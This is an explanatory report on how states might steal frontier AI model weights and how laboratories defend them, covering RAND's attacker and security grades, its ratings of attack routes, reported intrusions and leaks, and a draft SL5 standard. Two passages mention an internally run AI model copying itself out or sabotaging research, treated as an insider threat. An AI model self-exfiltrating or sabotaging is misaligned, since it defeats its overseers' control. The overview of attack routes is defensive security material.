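# Protecting frontier AI model weights from state theft, and how fast stolen technical material spreads

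## What would a state be stealing, and how are attackers and defences graded?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and sell access over the internet, so customers can use the models without getting the weights. A foreign state that copied the weights would have the model without paying to develop it. Over the past few years, security researchers have studied how a state might steal weights and what would stop it.

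States have long stolen weapons designs and industrial processes, and historians and economists have tried to measure how quickly the thieves caught up. Whether stolen model weights would spread at a similar pace depends first on what kind of thing they are.

### A file that is cheap to copy

A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the fixed numbers it uses in these calculations. The developer sets them by running enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting each weight in the direction that improves the model's predictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy institute RAND (2024) that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, singles out the weights for protection because they are the product of everything the developer has spent on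 computing, data and research.

A model's weights are stored as ordinary data, though the files are large. RAND put the size of frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, in the terabytes, though for closed models that rests on outside estimates. The size of Kimi K3 is known more precisely because the Chinese company Moonshot published it in July 2026 as an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may download. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for the individual weights), and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, which implies that Moonshot stores most of them in a compressed form. At sixteen bits each, a common format, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes, which would still fit on a single consumer hard drive.

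Making the file is expensive. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's first study, reports that the computing used to train a frontier model has grown roughly fivefold a year. A frontier run in 2026 therefore very probably costs more than those older models did, even allowing for cheaper chips.

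Such figures also tend to leave out most of what a developer spends. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of computing for the final training run of its V3 model and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. A thief who takes the weights avoids paying for the failed experiments as well as the final run.

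RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model of GPT-4's class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

### Weights, insights and outputs

Exfiltration means copying data out of a protected system without permission. The term fits the theft of weights well, since they are a discrete file in a known place. But a rival might also try to get the know-how behind the model, or simply collect what the model writes.

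The know-how is called algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include model architecture (their standard example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models), methods for refining a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year.

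An insight is much harder to protect than a file of weights. It exists in code, in internal documents, on whiteboards and in the heads of the people who use it, and some of the most valuable insights are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

Stolen weights work at once, but they are only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider what a rival would have gained by instead stealing a training technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, before its inventors published it. The technique trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The rival would have had no model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Such a technique could well be more valuable than weights to a state with its own laboratories and chips. A state without them would find it close to useless, except as something to sell.

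Outputs are the easiest of the three to obtain, because the developer sells them. In a procedure known as distillation, a rival can put many questions to a model, collect the answers and train its own model on them. The result is only an imitation, and the rival still has to do the training. Even so, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest grade of protection, lists outputs among the assets a laboratory must guard, along with the weights and the research.

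The categories overlap a little. The structure of a model's weights may reveal its architecture, so whoever takes the weights also gets some of the insights. The weights reveal much less about how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, or which experiments failed.

### What a state could do with a stolen model

The most obvious use of a stolen model is to run it where its developer can't see. Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It discovered this use partly because the models run on a system it oversees. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, contrasts this with open-weight models, which people run on their own hardware, out of the developer's view. A stolen model would be equally hidden, so an intelligence service could ask it questions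 that the service would never send to an American server.

It could also remove the safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Here too the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose users routinely strip out refusals, a practice called abliteration. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once the weights are public the safeguards are "effectively meaningless". A stolen copy would have no extra technical protection against this.

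A third use is to study the model for weaknesses. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter defending open weights, partly because they let people find and fix vulnerabilities. A state with a private copy could find vulnerabilities and leave them unfixed. Any method it found for misleading its copy would probably also work on the original, which by then might be handling other people's code and correspondence.

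Finally, a state could train the stolen model further or use it to do AI research. Thiergart and colleagues, who write for a non-profit group of security specialists called the SL5 Task Force, treat its use in research as the main reason anyone would need the highest level of protection. They describe a laboratory that is close to automating its own research, and whose best model is more valuable for speeding up work on the next one than for serving customers. A rival state would then have strong reasons to steal the model, or to sabotage it if it couldn't steal it.

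The US National Security Agency (NSA) recently warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, which makes the motive for theft more concrete. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that officials did not consider the danger immediate or widespread. According to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese news report, the NSA was concerned that an adversary who stole these discoveries or made them independently could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Such a discovery may be much smaller than the model that produced it, so a spy might reasonably prefer to steal it instead of the weights.

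How much a state should be willing to risk to steal a model's weights depends on how good the models it can already download are. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3, which can be downloaded, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but claims frontier-level performance in some categories. If that is roughly right, the thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and one it could have downloaded. That difference is largest, and the case for theft strongest, for a model that its developer uses internally and has not released. People who work on the problem take the threat seriously. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked as most important.

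Stealing a model's weights does not give a state the computers to run them or the developer's next model. The state must already own or rent many computers if it wants more than a handful of copies working at once. The developer also goes on training after the theft, so a state that stole one model and learned nothing about how to make another would eventually be left with an outdated one.

### Grading the attackers

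Knowing that an attacker is a state is not enough to plan a defence, because the same intelligence service may send a few thousand speculative emails one week and spend years on a single target. RAND therefore graded operations by the resources behind them, using levels it calls operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce these grades unchanged.

| Grade | Kind of operation | Team | Duration | Budget | Prior infrastructure and access |
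|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access to the target |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; an insider starts with significant access |
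| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state resources |

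The insider in the third row is a person with authorised access who leaks or steals, by choice or under pressure. RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences differ.

The distinction between OC4 and OC5 matters most here, and it is largely one of priority. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most. Which level a laboratory faces depends on how much a state wants its model. The laboratory cannot observe this, and it may change when the laboratory announces a breakthrough.

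The budgets count only spending on the specific operation, but a state that already has a stock of undisclosed software flaws can use one again at little extra cost. RAND therefore warns that the usual method of judging an attack's difficulty by what it would cost to mount from scratch makes states look weaker than they are.

### Grading the defences

RAND's security levels mirror the attacker grades. Each level describes the protection a system needs against operations of the same number:

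- SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2).
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3).
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by those institutions (OC5).

The levels are cumulative, and the measures each one requires get rapidly more expensive towards the top. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5, in which each level adds further controls to the protection for weights at the same level. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the likelier target.

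The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the lower levels. Up to SL4, a system "can likely" stop the attacker, but at SL5 one could only plausibly claim that it stops most attackers. Thiergart and colleagues keep this hedge in their own standard. It seems justified, because the levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts RAND interviewed agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation.

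A security level describes the odds of stopping a single operation, so defences that stop "most" operations can still fail against a state that keeps trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's defences defeat 95 per cent of OC4 operations and that a state tries 20 times. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender learns from the ones it catches and an attacker learns from the ones that fail.

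### Lead time and the three clocks

Defences that cannot be guaranteed to keep a state out for good may still delay it, and much of the argument about theft is about how long. Lead time is the period when a technology's owner has it and a rival does not. It can end without theft if the rival develops the technology independently, and it can stop mattering if something better comes along. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make both points about the "shelf life" of an insight, and note that some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks while others might stay valuable for years.

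Theft shortens the owner's lead only if it is faster than developing the same technology independently. The time it takes can be divided into three stages. The first, access, is complete when the thief, or somebody working for the thief, can reach the material. The second, transfer, is complete when the thief has a full copy. The third is complete when the thief has a working copy, meaning a model that answers questions on the thief's computers or, in the older cases, a bomb that explodes or a factory that turns out the product. If a rival would have needed 18 months to match a new model unaided, and theft takes six months for access, one for transfer and two for a working copy, the theft shortens the owner's lead by nine months.

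The clocks can start before the technology is finished. If a state placed an agent in a laboratory two years before a model was trained, the first clock, which measures access time, is close to zero for that model. The times also depend on what is stolen. Several terabytes of weights are hard to transfer out of the building, while an engineer can carry out an idea in his head with little difficulty. Producing a working copy is probably harder from an idea, because someone still has to build the model, whereas the weights are already a finished one.

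## By what routes could weights and designs be taken, and which have been used?

How long a thief needs to gain access depends on the route. RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for algorithmic insights. A vector is usually one step in a longer operation. For example, an attacker might get onto a company's network with an employee's password and then need a software flaw, or a second employee, to reach the machines that hold the weights.

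### How RAND arrived at its ratings

RAND listed a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack. It also listed some that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in operations that are still secret. It then estimated how likely each grade of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), was to succeed with each vector.

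The estimates are expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The others came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. They gave initial estimates, objected to some of RAND's draft scores, and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a strict average.

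A score of 1 means a single operation using the vector has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance of more than 80 per cent. RAND treats any score above 1 as feasible.

"Success" in these scores means only that a step brings the attacker closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away. RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, the lowest grade, so the scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against a better-protected laboratory. The exception is that if a vector involves defeating a particular defence, RAND assumed the target had that defence. The experts agreed much more closely about amateurs and criminals than about states, whose scores matter most here.

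The table gives the lowest and highest score within each category, taken from RAND's ratings of the individual vectors.

| Category | Number of vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
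| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

### Routes through the network

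An attacker can run unauthorised code on the target's machines, usually by exploiting a flaw in software already installed there. The cheapest way is to use a flaw that the manufacturer has fixed but the target has not yet patched. RAND gives even amateurs a 3 for this. Flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about, called zero-days, are harder to obtain. When RAND wrote, a single zero-day sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a criminal gang could afford some of them, and RAND gives gangs a 4.

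Only states score that high for having many zero-days. Monitoring software and a second line of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with 50. RAND expects the Chinese government to see most flaws found in China before anyone fixes them, because Chinese law requires the finder to tell the state before telling the manufacturer.

Defenders also have less time than they did when RAND collected its scores. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

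Credentials are the passwords and digital keys of legitimate users. The most common way to get them is social engineering, or tricking an employee into handing them over or letting the attacker in. Of the routes on the list, this one is open to the widest range of attackers. RAND gives amateurs a 3, a lone professional a 4 and all more capable attackers a 5. Once inside, an attacker can often use what he finds to get wider access, and gangs and states all score 5 on this too. RAND is particularly worried about legal and administrative staff who hold emergency access to everything, because some of them are not very technical and their access bypasses most of the other defences.

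It is much harder to undermine the access control system itself, meaning the encryption and the checks that verify credentials. Amateurs and lone professionals score 1 on all four vectors in this category, and OC5 operations never score above 4. States have still done it, sometimes for a very long time. For example, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the encryption device maker Crypto AG and weakened its products.

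An attacker can also go around the main security system by exploiting a configuration error, an old login method left switched on, or a second copy of sensitive data kept somewhere less well guarded. RAND rates the last of these highest in this category, with a score of 5 for both grades of state attacker. AI companies are especially exposed to it because they need their models in many places. RAND distinguishes training, research, internal use, service to customers and installation on another organisation's premises, and each can create another copy of the weights.

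The AI-specific category covers flaws in the specialised software that AI developers use, tampering with that software before it reaches them, and inputs that make the system hosting a model run an attacker's code. Gangs score 4 on all three. The other two vectors use the model's answers instead of the weights file. Model extraction tries to reconstruct the weights from those answers, and distillation uses them to train an imitation. RAND scored both low in 2024, with no more than a 3 for OC5, but marked all five vectors in this category as liable to change very rapidly. The experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible they were.

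### Routes through buildings, suppliers and staff

RAND's category of nontrivial access includes tapping communications, getting data out of networks with no outside connection, and reading the faint signals that equipment emits. Amateurs and lone professionals have almost no chance with any of these. An OC5 operation scores 5 for wiretaps and 4 for isolated networks, so disconnecting a machine from the internet is not enough to protect it from a state.

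Physical attacks range from leaving a small device in an office to seizing the data centre by military force. RAND scores criminal gangs 4 for planting the device but 1 for getting past guards and locks, where OC4 operations score 3 and OC5 operations score 5. OC5 operations score only 2 for military takeover, partly because the scores take account of whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead. The ratings mostly assume a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A company would find it much harder to defend itself against its own government if that government were prepared to use force or legal power.

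In a supply chain attack, the intruder first compromises someone the victim relies on, such as a software supplier, an equipment or service provider, or a contractor who holds confidential information. Thieves broke into the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. RAND gives gangs a 4 and both grades of state operation a 5 for tampering with purchased services, or with outside code that the victim builds into its own.

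Human intelligence means recruiting people inside an organisation or placing them there. RAND includes five methods in this category, which are bribery, extortion, getting one's own candidate hired, putting pressure on the organisation as a whole, and obtaining access that the organisation approves. All five score 5 for OC5, and unauthorised code is the only other category in which every method does. The step from OC4 to OC5 is large here. Planting a candidate scores 3 for a standard state operation (OC4), but a state that cares enough to spend years on it (OC5) will more than likely succeed. The experts disagreed about many of the details in this category but increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant danger and that companies should put serious effort into the problem.

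*Closing the AI Security Gap* adds a possible insider that RAND's list leaves out. An AI model that the company runs internally could try to copy itself out.

Some of these routes are open only to states. In the table of ratings, nine vectors are infeasible for attackers up to OC3 and feasible for those above it, although RAND puts the number at eight in its text. But most of a state's advantage comes from carrying out ordinary attacks more reliably. Gangs score 5 on two of the 38 vectors, standard state operations on nine and top-priority operations on 20, so a state that finds one route closed can try another.

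### Intrusions from outside

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. The New York Times, which made the intrusion public in July 2024, reported that the hacker had read employees' discussions of their work but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so by this account he took no weights. How he got in is not public. OpenAI's executives told their staff in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That attribution is the company's own, and it has not published its reasons.

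The intrusion into Microsoft's email also concerns OpenAI, which said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers had been reading some of its corporate email since late November. They had guessed the password of an old test account, which counts here as stolen credentials, and from there reached the mailboxes of senior managers and of security and legal staff. Microsoft named the group as Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. No other case described here is as firmly attributed to a state.

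Microsoft found no evidence that the hackers had reached its AI systems. In January it also found no evidence that they had reached its source code, but in March it reported that they had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories. Early statements about what an intruder did not take are therefore provisional, even from a company with excellent security staff.

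In the most recent intrusions, hackers tied to China probably broke into several US government systems with the help of Artex, an AI-powered hacking tool, the New York Times reported on 4 December 2026. Dnews' *NYT*, a Greek summary of the story, lists an intelligence analysis system, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Department of Agriculture. No AI company has been reported among the targets. According to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, a Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it for attack. Artex typically tries one known, unrepaired flaw after another. Exploiting such flaws is the first attack vector on RAND's list and one of the easiest, and Artex does it against many targets in quick succession.

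It is unclear what the hackers took or whether they got far. The attribution is not settled either, though officials called a link to China most likely and were more confident of it than they had been a week earlier. Part of the initial evidence was the use of Artex, which is weak evidence because other hackers could have adapted the same tool. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing denies accusations of this kind.

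The Artex case matters for model weights mainly because it affects how RAND's ratings should be read. RAND grades attackers by people, time and money, and its scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds. A tool that lets a small team try hundreds of targets increases the number of operations and reduces the resources each one needs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that it was seeing such tools more often, and that they increased the speed and scale of intrusions. The 2024 scores for the lower grades of attacker are probably now too low, at least for the vectors suited to automation, but nobody has published a revision.

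### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from an AI company is that by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had legitimate access to confidential material about its data centres. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he made a series of uploads to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, and they presented over 2,000 pages at the trial.

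The material Ding took covered the design of Google's own AI chips (its Tensor Processing Units), systems built around graphics processors, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer for training and running models. The trade secrets in the case do not include model weights.

While copying the files, he was also looking for business in China. A start-up, Rongshu, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that an intern used his Google identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. Coverage of the case describes no working system built from the stolen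 files.

The March 2024 indictment describes how Google discovered his uploads. In December 2023 its security staff noticed that he had uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He then resigned. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. It locked his laptop and searched his network activity logs. Google did not discover the main series of uploads until this search, about 19 months after the first one.

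In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding did apply to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, after the main uploads were over.

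The trade-secret convictions remained, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, well above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The theft has been proved, but the state's part in it has not. The judge's descriptions of the theft also conflict. At the sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen", but Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his August ruling, which found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The August description, if right, is more worrying, because it would mean that a disorganised amateur copied confidential files for nearly a year at one of the world's most capable technology companies.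 Google might not have looked back through its records if Ding had not gone on to advertise his new company. A trained agent would presumably have been more careful.

### Leaks without a thief

Weights have leaked by accident, or at least through carelessness. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and in March 2023 somebody posted them online for anyone to download. RAND considers this a definite case of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and a January 2024 leak from the French company Mistral an arguable second. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had received early access. Neither company has attributed its leak to a foreign state.

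In both cases the weights leaked from a copy that the developer had given to someone else. That fits the high scores RAND gives to additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. The leaks are limited evidence about the best-protected models, because Meta was already distributing Llama to outsiders and the leading American developers do not distribute their best models that way.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 as signs of a low baseline of security. In March a misconfigured content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model the company had not yet announced. Later that month Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group of users used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day the company began its limited release.

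The March mistakes belong in RAND's category of bypassed security, and the April one is a supply chain problem. Access through a contractor's account lets someone query a model but does not give them its weights. The essay does not report that anyone took the weights, nor does it link the group to a state. But a contractor's access did let outsiders reach a model that Anthropic was withholding from the general public.

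Every intrusion whose route is known used one of the easier methods on RAND's list: a guessed password, unpatched software, an employee with a cloud account, or a contractor. No AI company is publicly known to have lost secrets to a planted job candidate or to equipment that read signals from its machines. States may not have bothered with such methods while easier ones worked, or they may have used them without being caught, because the methods that are hardest to carry out are often also the hardest to detect.

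### Why the lack of a confirmed theft says little

The International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts from many countries, found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from autumn 2026, Alper writes that few cases are known but names none.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the model works for customers as before. The only signs of the theft are in the owner's records of who opened the file and what left the network. Running the copy elsewhere adds nothing to those records, and a skilled intruder will try to stay out of them or alter them.

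Before the public hears of a theft, the company has to notice the intrusion, work out what was copied, and decide to disclose it. Known cases show delays at each step. Google overlooked Ding's main uploads for about 19 months. Microsoft took until March to report that the hackers had reached its source code. OpenAI knew about the intrusion into its messaging system in spring 2023, but the public learned of it from a newspaper more than a year later.

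States are also better at hiding than the people in most of these cases. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most persistent groups, such as those that work for states, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An earlier RAND study found a median of five years between an exploit developer first finding a zero-day and an outsider detecting it.

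The absence of any confirmed state theft of a frontier model's weights is only weak evidence that none has happened, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance that some state has stolen such weights, and a 30 per cent chance that such a theft would be public by now. The lack of a confirmed case then lowers the 20 per cent only to about 15. Somebody would notice a leak onto a public download site with a probability of perhaps 99 per cent, so the lack of a known leak would lower the same 20 per cent to a quarter of 1 per cent. We can therefore be fairly sure that nobody has quietly posted the best closed models online, but much less sure that no intelligence service has a copy.

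The companies know more than they have published. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for information about the measures that protect them. In his view, China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing the weights of one advanced model. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters. Full answers would reveal any attempts the companies have kept private, but would not include those they failed to detect.

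## What would it take to protect the weights from a state?

A state has many ways to steal weights, so a laboratory gains little from defending against only one of them very well. RAND therefore set a benchmark for each of its five security levels, listing the minimum measures it thinks would stop the attackers that level is meant for. It placed most measures in the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with the attack vector that the measure defends against. RAND does not offer the lists as a complete standard, and it expects to correct them.

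### From ordinary office security to an isolated vault

SL1 is roughly the security a competent technology company already has. Staff log in with a password and a second factor, and the company encrypts the weights and records who opens them. This will stop a hobbyist trying known tricks on many targets at once, but RAND thinks it will stop hardly anyone else.

SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional who steals a password or finds a stray copy. The weights stay on servers, not laptops, and the decryption keys sit in a separate system. Anyone who works with the weights has to confirm their identity with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal by trickery than a code sent to a phone. The company also searches for untracked copies, sends its own staff fake phishing emails and hires outsiders to try to break in. But the whole development team may still have access to the weights,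 and RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks that remain.

At SL3 the company has to assume that the attacker already has inside access, as an employee or through an employee's laptop. It keeps only a few copies of the weights, in centrally managed locations. It also stops everyone, including authorised staff, from reading the weights directly, and makes them work through software that is hard to abuse. Even a function that returns one weight at a time is unsafe if an engineer can call it repeatedly until he has them all. Researchers who need more freedom can run their own code on a machine that limits how much data comes out, or work in a sealed room with no network, where no electronic device may enter or leave.

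RAND would allow no more than 100 people to run their own code against the weights through the output-limited machines, 50 to use the sealed room, and 20 to make copies. Two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code. Everyone with access would go through extensive screening every six months, and the company would train all staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. To guard against break-ins through a contractor, RAND would require suppliers whose staff or software could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself.

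SL4 is meant to protect against standard operations by states, which may know of dozens of software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND's measures therefore don't rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Each copy of the weights sits in a physically separate installation, and every connection to the outside goes through simple circuits that cannot run an intruder's code. Confidential computing, explained below, protects the weights while the model is running. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines, and phones stay out of the room. Any change to the code that guards the weights waits at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has hijacked several employees' computers can't propose and approve it overnight. The company also vets its investors, because an investor can put pressure on it.

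At SL5, the weights are either on a completely isolated network or inside a tamper-proof device. Armed guards protect the building, nobody works on the system alone, and staff regularly inspect the machines for drill holes and swapped cables. Software and hardware come from the company itself or from suppliers recommended by, for example, the national security community. Senior managers and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection, since a state might threaten them.

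Some of the requirements grow by simple multiplication:

| Level | Deadline for updating staff devices | Independent security layers | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks | None specified | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | About seven days | None specified | Qualified staff on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Two days for critical updates | Two | Two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is more |
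| SL4 | As SL3 | Four | About 100 or more, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level attackers |
| SL5 | As SL3 | Eight | As SL4, plus a dedicated team searching for unknown flaws |

An independent layer is one that should keep the weights safe even if every other layer fails completely. If an attacker had an even chance of defeating each layer, two layers would let through one operation in four, four layers one in 16, and eight layers one in 256. These odds hold only if the layers are independent, but a single administrator or a flaw in a shared component may defeat several at once.

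The deadlines for updates already look dated. A two-day deadline was strict in 2024, but attackers can now exploit a new flaw within hours of its discovery.

### A draft standard for the top level

RAND left much of SL5 for others to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues have begun that work. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants frontier laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Security staff from several of the leading laboratories contributed to version 0.1 of its standard, a preliminary draft dated March 2026.

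Thiergart and colleagues assume the same attacker as RAND's OC5, but RAND considered only the theft of weights. They also want to prevent tampering and disruption, and to protect the laboratory's research software and the data that goes into its models, which could carry a hidden attack. They treat an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider. This version has no measures specifically against such a model, although many of the defences against states would also obstruct it.

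The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. Each control is a short instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, control AC-3(2) requires two people to authorise certain actions, and the organisation decides which. An overlay fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, and an overlay shows them only what is new. The draft covers 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families.

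| Control family | Controls | Example of what the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Outside data waits in a separate staging area until it passes screening |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only tested and signed code runs next to the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity to each other before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Every entrance has two interlocking doors |
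| Programme management | 1 | Monitoring of staff increases with their access |
| Personnel security | 3 | Every job has one of five sensitivity levels |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts for AI chips specify their security features |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | The company inspects critical hardware before first use |
| System and communications protection | 11 | The network has no outside connection |
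| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed |

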